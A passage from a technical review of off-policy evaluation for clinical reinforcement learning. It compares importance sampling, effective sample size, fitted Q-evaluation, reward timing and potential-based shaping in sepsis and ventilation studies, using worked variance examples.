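The first estimate is impossible, since no patient's return can exceed 2. WIS cannot produce an estimate above 2, because it is a weighted average of observed returns, but it is biased in small samples. With a single patient, the weight cancels out, and WIS gives that patient's return whatever the target policy is. The bias disappears as the number of patients grows. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, found that the weighted versions are usually more accurate in practice, and that weighted PDIS tends to perform best of the four.

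### When the only reward comes at the end

If the reward is zero until the last step, every term in the PDIS sum vanishes except the last one. The last reward carries the ratios for all the steps, so its weight is the weight for the whole episode:

PDIS = (1/n) · Σᵢ γᵀ⁻¹ Wᵢ rᵢ,last = IS

Here T is the number of steps. PDIS reduces variance by not multiplying earlier rewards by later ratios. When the only reward is terminal, there are no earlier rewards, so PDIS equals ordinary importance sampling. Guo and colleagues use this equivalence in one of their proofs. It also holds when patients stay for different lengths of time, because each patient's final reward is still multiplied by all of that patient's ratios. WIS and weighted PDIS are also equal if all episodes have the same length. Otherwise they can differ, because weighted PDIS divides by a separate sum at each step.

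The sepsis experiments of Gottesman and colleagues included PDIS, but their reward was terminal, so per-step weighting offered no advantage over weighting whole trajectories. Across 50 random splits of the data, the unweighted estimates spread over a range many orders of magnitude wider than the −100 to +100 in which the true value must lie. The weighted estimates looked far more reasonable, but Gottesman and colleagues treat the unweighted results as a reason to distrust them too, since both use the same importance weights.

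### A ten-step example

The two treatments from the table can also show how much the timing matters. Suppose there are now ten steps, with the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 for the recommended treatment. The average ratio at each step is 1, and the average squared ratio is

0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64

After ten steps the average squared weight is 1.64¹⁰, or about 141. The average weight is still 1.

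If every patient earns a reward of 1 at the end, whatever the treatment, the outcome is certain and the true value is 1. The IS estimate from one patient is that patient's weight, which has a variance of 140.7 − 1 = 139.7. PDIS gives the same result.

Now suppose every patient earns 0.1 at each step instead. The total is still 1, so weighting whole returns still gives a variance of 139.7. PDIS multiplies the first reward by one ratio, the second by two, and so on. The weights after s and t steps have a covariance of 1.64ᵐ − 1, where m is the smaller of s and t. Adding this up over all pairs of steps gives

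0.1² × Σₛ Σₜ (1.64ᵐ − 1) = 13.3

These variances are for one patient, and averaging over n patients divides them by n. To estimate the value with a standard error of 0.1, a study would need about 14,000 patients if it used the terminal reward, or if it used the dense reward and weighted the whole return. It would need about 1,300 if it used the dense reward with PDIS.

Other ways of distributing the same total give different results:

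| Certain rewards, adding up to 1 | Variance under IS | Variance under PDIS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at step 10 | 139.7 | 139.7 |
| 0.01 at every step, plus 0.9 at step 10 | 139.7 | 119.6 |
| 0.05 at every step, plus 0.5 at step 10 | 139.7 | 55.7 |
| 0.1 at every step | 139.7 | 13.3 |
| 1 at step 5 | 139.7 | 10.9 |
| 1 at step 1 | 139.7 | 0.6 |

The PDIS estimate has a lower variance with a single reward at step 5 than with ten equal rewards, even though the single reward is sparse. PDIS benefits from early rewards, and a dense reward helps only because some of it comes early. In the second row, which resembles a mixed clinical reward with a dominant terminal component, PDIS reduces the variance by only 14%.

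Most of the variance comes from very few patients. About one in 1,024 receives the recommended treatment at all ten steps and has a weight of 357. These patients account for 88% of the average squared weight. A patient who receives it at five of the ten steps has a weight of 0.006. In a sample of 1,000 patients, there is a 38% chance that nobody received the recommended treatment at every step. In such samples, the IS estimate averages only 0.65, and it isn't possible to tell from the spread of the weights that the patients with the largest weight are missing.

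Longer episodes increase the variance of the importance weight. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example where the exact variance is 2.8 at 4 steps, 256 at 16 steps and 5.8 billion at 64. When the variance was estimated from 100,000 simulated episodes, the estimate was lower at 64 steps than at 32, because the episodes responsible for most of the variance were too rare to appear. In the experiments of *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026), the computed values were often too large for the computer's number format and became infinite.

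WIS would return exactly 1 for every row of the table, because all patients have the same return and any weighted average of identical numbers is that number. The example therefore isolates the variance of the weights in the two unnormalised estimators. It doesn't show how precise WIS would be with real outcomes, where some patients live, others die, and the estimate depends on which of them have the large weights.

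### Effective sample size

The usual measure of this problem is the effective sample size (ESS):

ESS = (Σᵢ Wᵢ)² / Σᵢ Wᵢ²

The ESS is n when all n patients have the same weight, and close to 1 when one patient has nearly all the weight. For patients A, B and C it is 3.96² / 10.76, or about 1.5. Elvira (2018) traces the ESS to a ratio between the variances of the weighted estimator and a plain average of samples drawn directly from the target. An ESS of 50 means that the estimate is roughly as precise as a plain average over 50 patients treated under the target policy.

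In *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023) study sepsis treatment with a reward of 100 if the patient survives for 48 hours and 0 otherwise, and no intermediate rewards. They selected policies by WIS on validation data and accepted only those with an ESS of at least 200. On the test data, the policy from their proposed method had an estimated value of 91.62 with a standard error of 2.12, and an ESS of 178. The doctors' treatment had a value of 90.29 with a standard error of 0.51, based on all 2,894 test patients.

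The standard errors agree well with the ESS. A plain average over 178 patients with 92% survival would have a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. The estimated gain of 1.33 points is smaller than this error, so these records are not enough to show that the learned policy is better than the doctors.

ESS depends only on the weights, so replacing a terminal reward with a dense one does not change it. The replacement can change which weights the estimator applies to the rewards. With weighted PDIS, each step has its own ESS, calculated from the weights up to that step. In the ten-step example with 1,000 patients, it is about 610 after the first step, 84 after the fifth and 7 after the tenth. With a dense reward, the estimator therefore has an ESS of about 610 for the first reward and 84 for the fifth, but still only about 7 for the last.

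Futoma, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2020) ran into this limit in practice in *POPCORN*. They studied treatment for dangerously low blood pressure in 10,142 intensive care stays, with up to 71 hourly decisions per patient. Their dense reward gave up to 1 point an hour, with the full point for a mean arterial pressure of at least 65 mmHg. They used weighted PDIS, the estimator that should benefit most from such a reward. It was reliable on simulated data, but its variance on the real records was too high for it to be usable.

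Futoma and colleagues solved the problem by changing the policy. They added a penalty for low ESS to the training objective and prohibited any action that doctors chose with an estimated probability below 3%. Both changes push the target policy towards what doctors already do.

The same problem appears in the ten-step example if the target policy always gives the recommended treatment and doctors gave it only 10% of the time. A dense reward cannot make up for overlap this poor. Even with a reward of 0.1 at every step, the PDIS variance is about 136 million.

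Papers define the ESS differently. Gottesman and colleagues use the term for the number of patients with a non-zero weight, which is never smaller than the ESS from the formula. Futoma and colleagues add up the ESS over all the steps, so their total can exceed the number of patients. A sample can also have a high ESS because the patients with the largest weights are missing from it. In the ten-step example, a sample of 1,000 patients that includes one with a weight of 357 has an ESS of about 7. Without that patient, the ESS is typically about 26, although the estimate is worse.

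### Policies that always choose the same action

Many learning algorithms produce a deterministic policy, which always chooses the same action in a given state. Its probability for a recorded action is therefore either 1 or 0. If the doctor and the policy disagree at any step, the ratio for that step is zero, which makes the weight for the patient's whole episode zero.

In the ten-step example, if the policy always gave the recommended treatment, only one patient in 1,024 would have treatment that matched it throughout, and that patient would have a weight of 1,024. With a terminal reward, the variance for this policy is 1,023, compared with 139.7 for the policy that follows its recommendation 90% of the time. PDIS with the dense reward reduces the 1,023 to 60. A patient whose treatment first departs from the policy at step 6 still contributes the first five rewards, but would contribute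 nothing with a terminal reward.

Weighted importance sampling (WIS), which divides by the sum of the weights, does not remove the problem. Guo and colleagues prove this with a chain of H steps, in which a patient receives a reward of 1 at the end only if the first of two actions is taken at every step. The recorded actions are random, and the target policy always takes the first action, so its true value is 1. The WIS estimate is exactly 1 if at least one patient's recorded actions all match the target policy; otherwise, Guo and colleagues set it to 0. With 1,000 patients, the chance of an estimate of 0 is 38% for ten steps and 99.6% for eighteen. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes this behaviour as counterintuitive, because random actions cover every state and action well, and a moderately large set of such records ought to be enough to evaluate any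 policy.

The patients with nonzero weights also tend to have short stays. If doctors agree with the policy half of the time, one patient in 8 matches it throughout a 3-step stay, but only one in 8,192 throughout a 13-step stay. Importance sampling would correct for this by giving the matching long-stay patients much larger weights, but a database with a few thousand patients may not contain any such patients. This helps to explain why the matching patients in Gottesman and colleagues' study had short stays, averaging only 6 steps even for the policy that always took the doctors' most common action.

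The same study estimated the value of never giving fluids or vasopressors. Under weighted PDIS, this policy appeared to outperform all the others, including the doctors'. The calculation kept only patients who had received neither treatment, most of whom had not been very ill. If doctors sometimes left very sick patients untreated, a large enough database would include some of these patients, and their enormous weights would lower the estimate, but a sample of ordinary size contains none.

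Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*, expect the same failure with a mixed reward. They use the reward of Raghu and colleagues without the lactate term and apply it hourly. They argue that a policy of withholding treatment from critical patients could get a misleadingly high value. Doctors rarely withhold it, so the weights of the patients who died would be close to zero, and most of the negative rewards would drop out of the estimate. The hourly rewards do not prevent this, because those patients' hourly rewards would drop out too. Nanayakkara and colleagues decided not to use statistical OPE.

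One remedy is to evaluate a policy that allows several actions in each state. Gottesman and colleagues recommend this and add that doctors may prefer a choice of reasonable treatments to a single instruction. However, the estimate then describes the more flexible policy, whose value may differ a good deal from that of the deterministic version. For example, a policy that takes the recommended action 90% of the time does so at all ten steps for only 35% of patients.

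Another way to reduce the variance is to change only a few of the doctors' decisions. At any step where the target policy chooses each action with the same probability as the doctors, the ratio is 1 and adds no variance. If the two policies in the ten-step example differed at only three steps, the variance with a terminal reward would be 3.4. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) is part of a line of research on policies close to current practice. A small change to existing care is also easier to test in a clinical trial.

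### When per-step weights do not help

PDIS usually has lower variance than IS, but not always. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) gives a counterexample with two steps and two actions. In the recorded data, each action is taken with probability 0.5 at each step, while the target policy takes the first action with probability 0.6. Every patient receives a reward of 1 at the first step, and only patients given the second action at the second step receive another 1. The variance is 0.12 under IS and 0.2448 under PDIS.

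In ordinary importance sampling, the second ratio multiplies both rewards. This ratio is 1.2 for patients who miss the second reward and 0.8 for the others. The larger ratio increases the weight on the first reward of patients who miss the second, which partly makes up for the missing reward. PDIS doesn't apply the second ratio to the first reward, so it removes this compensation.

Rewards for changes in a score can produce a much larger effect. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, a SOFA score that rises by 2 and later falls by 2 gives rewards of −0.6 and then +0.6. Suppose this happens to every patient in the ten-step example, with the rise at the first step and the fall at the tenth. Without discounting, every return is 0, so IS gives exactly 0 with no variance. PDIS multiplies the first reward by a one-step weight and the second by a ten-step weight, so they no longer cancel, and the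 variance is 50.

Liu and colleagues also prove that PDIS does no worse than IS if, roughly, patients with large weights tend to have large weighted rewards. They expect this to hold when the target policy is close to optimal, because such a policy favours treatments that lead to higher rewards. Their proof assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so it doesn't cover a reward such as the change in SOFA, which can be negative.

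A more common limitation is that late rewards are still weighted by long products of ratios. If the ten-step example had twenty steps, with the same total reward of 1 spread evenly, the PDIS variance would rise from 13.3 to about 522. This is much lower than the 19,800 for a terminal reward, but 39 times the figure for ten steps. Liu and colleagues show that, under fairly general conditions, the variance of IS grows exponentially with the number of steps. The variance of PDIS does too, if the discount factor is close to 1 and the average reward does not shrink quickly over time. A dense reward that stays about the same at every step meets both conditions.

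Heavy discounting can stop the exponential growth. In the ten-step example, the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.64 per step, which a discount factor of 0.78 or less would offset. The estimate could then be precise, but it would almost ignore whether the patient survived, because an outcome at the eighteenth step would count for only about 1.5% of its full value.

Shortening the time step increases the number of importance ratios, from 18 in a 72-hour record at 4-hour steps to 72 at hourly steps. Hourly rewards provide more frequent information about the patient, but the weight on the last reward includes all 72 ratios. Whether this raises the variance depends on how much the two policies differ in each hour, so more frequent rewards alone do not guarantee a better estimate.

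### Dropping old ratios

PDIS leaves out the ratios that come after a reward, and some estimators also leave out ratios from long before it. Guo and colleagues propose *incremental importance sampling*, which keeps only the ratios for the last k steps before each reward. With k = 3, the variance for the terminal reward in the ten-step example would fall from 139.7 to 3.4.

Unlike the later ratios, the old ones can matter, because early treatment can affect late outcomes. Let A be the product of the ratios that the estimator drops, B the product of those it keeps, and r the reward. Since A averages 1,

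E[A · B · r] = E[B · r] + Cov(A, B · r)

The left side is the correct value, E[B · r] is what remains after dropping A, and the covariance is the resulting error. The error is zero if the early decisions are unrelated to the later weighted reward. It is also zero in the ten-step example, because every patient earns the same reward.

Suppose instead that patients survive if their first treatment is the recommended one and die otherwise. With a reward of 1 for survival, the target policy has a value of 0.9. Without the first ratio, the estimate averages 0.5, the survival rate under the doctors. In effect, the shortened estimator evaluates a policy that follows the doctors' choices until the last k steps and the target policy from then on.

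Guo and colleagues choose k separately for each reward. For each possible k, they estimate the squared bias from the covariance, add the estimated variance, and pick the k with the lowest total. With enough data, the method keeps the ratios needed to remove the bias. The choice is less reliable when data are limited, because estimating the covariance requires the same long products of ratios that make the original estimate noisy.

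Dropping old ratios suits rewards that depend mainly on recent treatment. Guo and colleagues were thinking of type 1 diabetes, where this morning's blood sugar depends on last night's but only weakly on last week's. In a simulation with fifty nearly independent episodes in a row, their method had about a tenth of the mean squared error of the standard estimators. Sepsis is harder because, as Gottesman and colleagues mention, excess fluid can build up in the tissues and damage organs later, so a dose on the first day may affect survival many steps later. In the same patients, dropping the old ratios might be safe with a dense reward for blood pressure but would not be with a terminal reward for survival.

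Another group of methods, called marginalised or stationary importance sampling, averages the old ratios instead of dropping them. Patients who reach the same state and receive the same action at the same step all get the same weight:

E[wₜ | s, a] = dₜ^π(s, a) / dₜ^b(s, a)

The numerator is how often the target policy would reach that state and action at step t, and the denominator is how often the behaviour policy does. Liu and colleagues show that if these ratios are known and stay within fixed limits, the variance grows no faster than the square of the number of steps. This holds for late rewards as well as early ones, so a terminal reward need not make the variance grow exponentially. In short episodes, the method can still have higher variance than IS. In another of their two-step examples, the variance is 0.32 with the exact ratios and 0.2304 under IS.

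In practice, researchers have to estimate the ratios, and errors in them bias the result. The method also requires a state that contains everything in the patient's history that affects what happens next. A state that includes the current blood pressure but not the fluid already given would probably fail this requirement. Without such a state, according to *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?*, the variance of general-purpose methods usually grows exponentially with the number of decisions, even when they add a learned value function to the weights.

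## Learned value functions and the timing of rewards

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), proposed in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019), estimates a policy's value without multiplying action ratios. It learns a function Q(s, a), the expected return if a patient in state s receives treatment a and the target policy makes every later decision. FQE needs only the recorded steps and the target policy, not the probability that doctors would choose each treatment. The timing of rewards still matters because FQE learns the value of each step from its own estimate for the next one.

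### How fitted Q-evaluation works

Each recorded step supplies a state s, a treatment a, a reward r and the next state s′. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Start with any function Q₀, for example zero everywhere.
2. For every recorded step, compute the target y = r + γ · Qₖ₋₁(s′, π(s′)), where π(s′) is the treatment the target policy would choose next. The last step of a stay has no next state, so there y = r.
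3. Fit a regression model, such as a neural network, that predicts y from s and a. This model is Qₖ.
4. Compute new targets from Qₖ and fit again, for K rounds in all.
5. Average Q(s₀, π(s₀)) from the last round over the patients' starting states s₀.

If the policy allows several treatments in a state, FQE averages Q over them using the policy's probabilities.

A patient whose doctor disagreed with the policy still contributes to the FQE estimate. If the doctor gave a high dose, FQE uses what followed to learn the value of a high dose in that state. Importance sampling would give this patient a weight of zero if the policy never chose that dose. However, FQE must extrapolate the value of π(s′) when no doctor chose that treatment in a similar state.

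In *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tang and Wiens (2021) found that FQE ranked candidate policies in a simulated sepsis task better than three other OPE methods, including WIS. FQE also took a lot of computation, because every candidate needs its own series of fits, while WIS can use one model of the doctors' behaviour for all of them. In the benchmark of Voloshin and colleagues, FQE came within 10% of the best method in 23.7% of conditions, compared with 4.7% for weighted PDIS. FQE did especially well with little data, and poorly when the regression model could not represent the true value function.

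### A terminal reward on its way back

Suppose a patient survives an 18-step stay and earns 100 at the end, without discounting. After the first round, FQE has learned that the last step is worth 100 and every other step 0. After the second round, it has also learned the value of step 17. The first step keeps a value of 0 until round 18. (If the state does not show how far the stay has progressed, the reward can reach some early states sooner.)

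The table shows the estimated value of the first step under three rewards that add up to 100. The last column assumes that each fit loses 1% of the value it takes from the next step.

| Reward | 1 round | 9 rounds | 17 rounds | 18 rounds | 18 rounds with 1% losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at step 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 84.3 |
| 10 spread evenly, plus 90 at step 18 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 100 | 85.1 |
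| 5.6 at every step | 5.6 | 50.0 | 94.4 | 100 | 91.9 |

Running more rounds fixes the zeros and takes only computing time. The losses in the last column are harder to fix. Spreading the reward evenly roughly halves them, because each point then passes through half as many fits on average. The mixed reward barely reduces them, since most of its points still start from step 18.

This advantage depends on errors being proportional to the value passed back, and they need not be. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, derive an exact formula for a fixed sequence of states without discounting:

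error at step t = eₜ + eₜ₊₁ + … + e₁₈

The error in the starting value is the sum of the gaps between Q at each step and the reward plus Q at the next. If all 18 gaps are +1 point, the starting value is 18 points too high. If the gaps are random and independent, average zero, and have a typical size of 1 point, the typical error is √18, or about 4.2 points. The training loss is the same in both cases, so a small loss does not guarantee an accurate value.

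The formula contains no rewards, so a dense reward helps only if it makes the gaps smaller. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues tested an artificial task with a dense reward of −1 at every step. When they lengthened the episode from 512 to 4,096 steps, the error of one-step learning grew about a thousandfold. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) reports the same build-up of error, which tuning the algorithm's settings did not remove. The tasks in both studies are far longer than a typical sepsis record.

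Adding up several recorded rewards before using Q also shortens the path. However, the doctors chose the treatments in between, so the target then partly measures their policy.

Evidence from intensive care shows that a model can learn the value of earlier states from a terminal reward. In *Robust Real-Time Mortality Prediction in the Intensive Care Unit*, Frost, Li and Harris (2024) trained a model on 65,000 patients in Boston with a reward of 1 for death, 0 otherwise, and no discounting. They trained it to predict each patient's risk using its own prediction for a later state as the target, and compared it with models trained directly on the outcome. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a patient who died above one who survived. For death within 28 days, the model that learned from later states scored 0.839, and the one trained directly on 28-day deaths scored 0.796.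 On patients from Salzburg, the scores were 0.788 and 0.688. Direct training was better only for death within one day.

Frost and colleagues attribute the gain to lower variance. If two patients pass through a similar state and only one dies, direct training may assign their earlier states risks of 100% and 0%. Learning from the shared state gives both a risk of 50%. Of six minimum gaps between states, ranging from 4 to 120 hours, 24 hours worked best overall, but 48 hours worked better for predicting 7-day and 28-day deaths.

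This model predicted outcomes under the doctors' own treatment, so it didn't need to estimate the value of treatments that nobody gave. Evaluating a different policy is harder. In *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that errors grew substantially in a range of tasks, even with features from networks already trained on the same task. The results were stable only when the recorded data were very close to what the target policy would have produced.

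### Ventilator-free days, at the end or every hour

In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) compared two timings of the same reward while training programs to recommend six ventilator settings. Their records cover 12,572 patients and 1.25 million hours of ventilation in hourly steps, about 97 per episode. They used ventilator-free days rather than mortality, which they considered a poor measure of ventilation because it also depends on the underlying disease. A patient who comes off the ventilator after 5 days and stays off it has 23 such days in a 28-day period. If the patient dies or needs the ventilator again, the count stops there, and a patient who dies on the ventilator has 0.

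With the ventilator-free days paid hourly, the reward for each hour is

r = range − 1 + w · (ventilator-free days / 28)

The range term, which runs from 0 to 1, is the weighted share of seven measurements, such as blood pH and heart rate, that lie within safe limits. The −1 is a time penalty that stops a policy from prolonging ventilation just to collect the range term. The alternative gives the last term once, at the end of the episode.

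Giving the reward at the end made the results very sensitive to the weight w. Yousuf and colleagues trained five policies at each weight and used FQE to check whether episodes with better range scores also had higher Q-values. A large weight made the range term irrelevant, while a small one left the final reward with little influence on early hours unless γ was very high. A very high γ can make the estimates noisier where data are sparse. At γ = 0.99, a reward received at hour 97 is discounted to 38% of its full value when assessed from hour 1.

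They therefore chose hourly rewards and compared them with a terminal reward of +100 for survival or −100 for death. The table shows how an episode's average Q-value correlated with its range score and length.

| Reward | Correlation with range score | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly ventilator-free days and range | 0.37 | −0.33 |
| Terminal mortality and range | 0.04 | −0.33 |
| Terminal mortality only | −0.04 | −0.31 |

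Yousuf and colleagues conclude that their reward captures both medical aims better. The range column supports this, but the length column hardly changes. A correlation of about 0.37 also appeared when the reward included no ventilator-free days, so the hourly component may have been too small to matter. The comparison with mortality changes the outcome, its scale and its timing together, so it cannot isolate the effect of timing. The correlations also do not measure accuracy, because nobody knows the policies' true values.

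### Why hourly payment can reward longer stays

Suppose every survivor earned 1 point per hour on the ventilator. Two days of ventilation would earn 48 points and fourteen days would earn 336, so a policy could raise its value by keeping recovering patients on the ventilator. Yousuf and colleagues rule out an hourly reward for survival because, unlike ventilator-free days, it does not shrink to zero as ventilation approaches the 28-day limit.

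The shrinking payment does not solve the problem by itself. For a patient who comes off the ventilator for good after L hours, the hourly payments add up to

w · L · (1 − L/672)

This total rises with the length of ventilation up to 14 days and then falls, so it is the same for a patient ventilated for 2 days as for one ventilated for 26. The time penalty has to reverse the incentive to prolong ventilation. If the range term averages 0.7, the net reward is −0.3 per hour before the reward for ventilator-free days is added, and shorter ventilation always gives a higher total as long as w is no greater than 0.3. With w = 1, 14 days of ventilation would give a total of 67.2, and 2 days only 30.2.

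Hourly rewards also use information from the future. The first hour's reward depends on when the doctors eventually took the patient off the ventilator, but FQE treats it as a result of the first hour's settings, even if the target policy would have taken the patient off sooner. The estimate therefore mixes the target policy's choices with the consequences of the doctors' later ones, so it is not the expected number of ventilator-free days under the target policy.

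A single reward at the end avoids this, but the model's state must then include how long the patient has been on the ventilator. Yousuf and colleagues do not list this among their state variables. Without it, two patients can have identical states in their last hour but receive very different rewards.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Wise Reward*, study the general case, in which only a score for the whole episode is available. They warn that standard methods can then evaluate policies with large bias and variance. Instead, they fit a reward for each step by least squares, so that the rewards in each episode add up to its score. This assumes that the score is a sum of separate contributions, which is plausible for the energy a car uses but less so for survival, where one treatment may work only after another.

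### Noise from missing measurements

Intermediate rewards introduce measurement error at every step. In the ventilation study, four of the seven measurements in the range term come from blood samples, and these four carry two-thirds of the weight. Yousuf and colleagues use the last value for the hours between samples. If the laboratory tests a patient's blood every six hours, each result affects six hourly rewards.

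Repeated values make the noise worse. If six separate readings have independent errors of typical size 1, their sum has a typical error of √6, or about 2.4. If one reading is copied six times, the sum has a typical error of 6. The reward also jumps when a reading crosses a safe limit. The upper limit for oxygen pressure in the blood is 80 mmHg, and this measurement has a weight of 2 out of 12, so a reading of 81 instead of 79 lowers the reward by about 0.17 per hour, or a full point over six hours. Hourly rewards give the data more reward values than a single terminal reward would, but six rewards based on the same reading do not provide six times as much information.

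### Values and coverage

Yousuf and colleagues used a version of FQE to estimate the value of three learned policies and of the clinicians' treatment. They also measured coverage, which is higher when a policy's choices more closely match the recorded ones.

| Policy | Coverage | Estimated value | Gain over clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | not reported | −8.83 | – |
| HybridIQL | −0.38 | −6.90 | 1.93 |
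| FactoredCQL | −28.53 | −5.42 | 3.41 |
| HybridEDAC | −38.13 | −3.02 | 5.81 |

The higher a learned policy's estimated value, the less its treatment choices match those in the records. HybridEDAC may be the best policy, or FQE may be overestimating the value of treatments that doctors rarely gave. The estimates are consistent with both explanations, and Yousuf and colleagues acknowledge that FQE can overestimate when a policy departs far from the data. They prefer HybridIQL, the policy whose choices are closest to the doctors'.

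In a further test, the researchers grouped HybridIQL's continuous settings into ranges and then converted each range back into a single number. FQE's estimates depended heavily on the conversion method. With three of the four methods, FQE greatly overestimated the values or failed to converge. The fourth, which used the most common recorded setting in each range, avoided both problems.

### Scale and discount

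Multiplying every reward by 10 also multiplies the values and their errors by 10, so in principle the estimate is just as reliable as before. In practice, the change in scale can affect how a neural network learns if its training settings stay the same.

The relative size of the rewards matters more, because the regression minimizes squared error. With 20% mortality, a terminal reward of ±100 has a standard deviation of 80. Over 97 hours, a patient with every measurement in range earns only 9.7 points more than one with a range score of 0.9. A model can therefore reduce its error far more by predicting survival better than by predicting the range term better. This may explain why the range term had almost no influence when Yousuf and colleagues combined it with mortality. The value errors that Luo and colleagues found under rewards with a large terminal component may have a similar cause.

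Discounting limits the build-up of errors to roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. At γ = 0.99 this is 100 steps, which has little effect in an 18-step stay. At γ = 0.9 it is 10 steps, but a reward at step 18 then counts for only 17% of its size at step 1. The error bound that Le and colleagues prove for FQE contains the factor γ^½ / (1 − γ)^(3/2), which is 30 at γ = 0.9 and 995 at γ = 0.99. These are worst-case figures for episodes without a fixed end, but they show why a high discount factor requires more accurate fits. The bound also grows as patients under the target policy become less like those in the records.

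A dense reward makes a lower discount factor γ more acceptable, since less of the return arrives late. A lower γ can even help when learning a policy. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that it has the same effect as planning for the worst among a set of plausible models. In evaluation, a lower γ only changes the quantity being estimated.

How much a delayed reward is discounted also depends on the step length. Sun and Tang compared steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours in records of up to 80 hours, using γ = 0.99 per step during learning. At the first step of an 80-hour record, the final reward for survival is discounted to 91% of its value with 8-hour steps, but to 45% with 1-hour steps. A discount of 0.99 per 4-hour step is equivalent to 0.9975 per 1-hour step. Policies learned with 1-hour and 2-hour steps still performed best overall in one of their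 two learning set-ups, despite the larger number of steps and heavier discounting. Sun and Tang used WIS to compare the policies, so their results do not show how FQE would perform.

### The trained policy's own values

Many learning algorithms already produce Q-values, and it is tempting to report these as the policy's value. They come from a different target:

y = r + γ · maxₐ Q(s′, a)

Taking the maximum tends to select treatments whose values are too high by chance. If 25 treatments are equally good and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest estimate is on average about 2 points too high. The target for the previous step includes this error, and taking the maximum at that step adds another. Rhee measured such an overestimate in the stroke registry. Some algorithms deliberately lower the values of rare treatments, which can make Q-values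 too low instead.

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) uses the treatment that the target policy would choose, so it avoids repeatedly taking the highest current estimate. But the policy may still have chosen its treatments because of chance patterns in the training data. Tang and Wiens therefore run FQE on separate validation patients. This does not help with treatments that doctors never gave, because the validation records lack them too.

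### Values as probabilities

Values learned from sparse rewards can be easier to interpret than those learned from dense rewards. If the only reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, and γ = 1, the value is the probability of survival. An estimate of 1.04 is then plainly wrong, whereas a value of −8.83 under the ventilation reward has no obvious meaning to a clinician. With discounting, the value no longer equals the probability of survival. At γ = 0.99, a 90% chance of surviving an 18-step stay has a value of only 0.76.

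Researchers can also check whether predicted probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. To do this, they can use FQE to evaluate the doctors' own policy. If it predicts 80% survival for a group of 200 new patients, about 160 should survive, give or take 6. Researchers can also compare predicted and observed averages for a dense return, but mortality predictions are easier to interpret and to compare with those of other risk models. AUROC does not test calibration because it depends only on how patients are ranked, and halving every predicted risk leaves the ranking unchanged. Good calibration for the doctors' policy does not guarantee good calibration for the target policy, whose outcomes nobody has observed.

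In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) use values as probabilities to search for dead-ends, states in which a patient will die whatever the treatment. They train one network with a reward of −1 for death and another with a reward of +1 for recovery, with no other rewards and no discounting. If the networks were exact, the first network's value, with its sign reversed, would be the lowest probability of death that any later treatment could achieve, and the second's would be the highest probability of recovery. Since every recorded stay ends in death or recovery, the two probabilities should add up to 1, which researchers can check without knowing any patient's outcome.

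These values assume the best possible later treatment, so at least as many patients should die as the first network predicts. Observed deaths can therefore show that its predictions are too high, but not that they are too low. The training method also affects calibration. Only 1,881 of the 19,611 patients died, so Fatemi and colleagues added the final steps of two patients who died to every batch of 62 ordinary steps. If stays average 13 steps, an ordinary batch contains about 0.5 such steps, and the addition raises this to 2.5. This gives the network more examples of death, but makes death about five times as common in training as in the patient data.

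A true dead-end has a 100% probability of death, but Fatemi and colleagues did not take the values literally and raised their highest alert when the median value across the 25 treatments implied a probability of 25%. They chose this threshold because it best balanced missed cases against false alarms. The values could therefore help identify patients at high risk, but a clinician could not read 25% as a one-in-four chance of death without a separate calibration check.

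## Dense rewards that leave the estimated quantity unchanged

Most intermediate rewards change what a policy's value measures. With a reward for SOFA and lactate, for example, the value combines survival with how those two measurements change over time. *Potential-based shaping* adds a reward at every step without changing the quantity being estimated. It leads directly to the doubly robust estimator, a standard method that combines importance weights with a learned value function.

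### The shaping theorem

The designer chooses a function Φ(s), called the potential, that scores how promising each state is. The reward for a step from state s to state s′ becomes

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that this addition leaves the optimal policy unchanged for any potential. It also proved that an added reward of any other form can make a worse policy look optimal in some decision problem, unless the designer can assume more about the problem.

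Adding up the shaped rewards over an episode of T steps shows why the theorem holds:

G′ = G + γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first state and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the potential is zero at the end, the shaped return is the original return minus the starting potential, Φ(s₀). Treatment cannot affect a patient's condition on arrival, so this difference is the same under every policy, and adding Φ(s₀) back recovers the original return. Klassen (2016) notes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the shift in value holds for any policy, not only the optimal one. Evaluation depends on this generality because the target policy is rarely optimal.

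The earlier example patient had SOFA scores of 8, 8, 10 and 6. If the potential is −0.3 times the score and there is no discounting, the three shaping rewards are 0, −0.6 and +3.0. The last is large because the potential must be zero at the end of the episode, so it rises from −3.0 to 0. The shaping rewards sum to 2.4, and adding the starting potential of −2.4 cancels them, leaving only the reward for survival.

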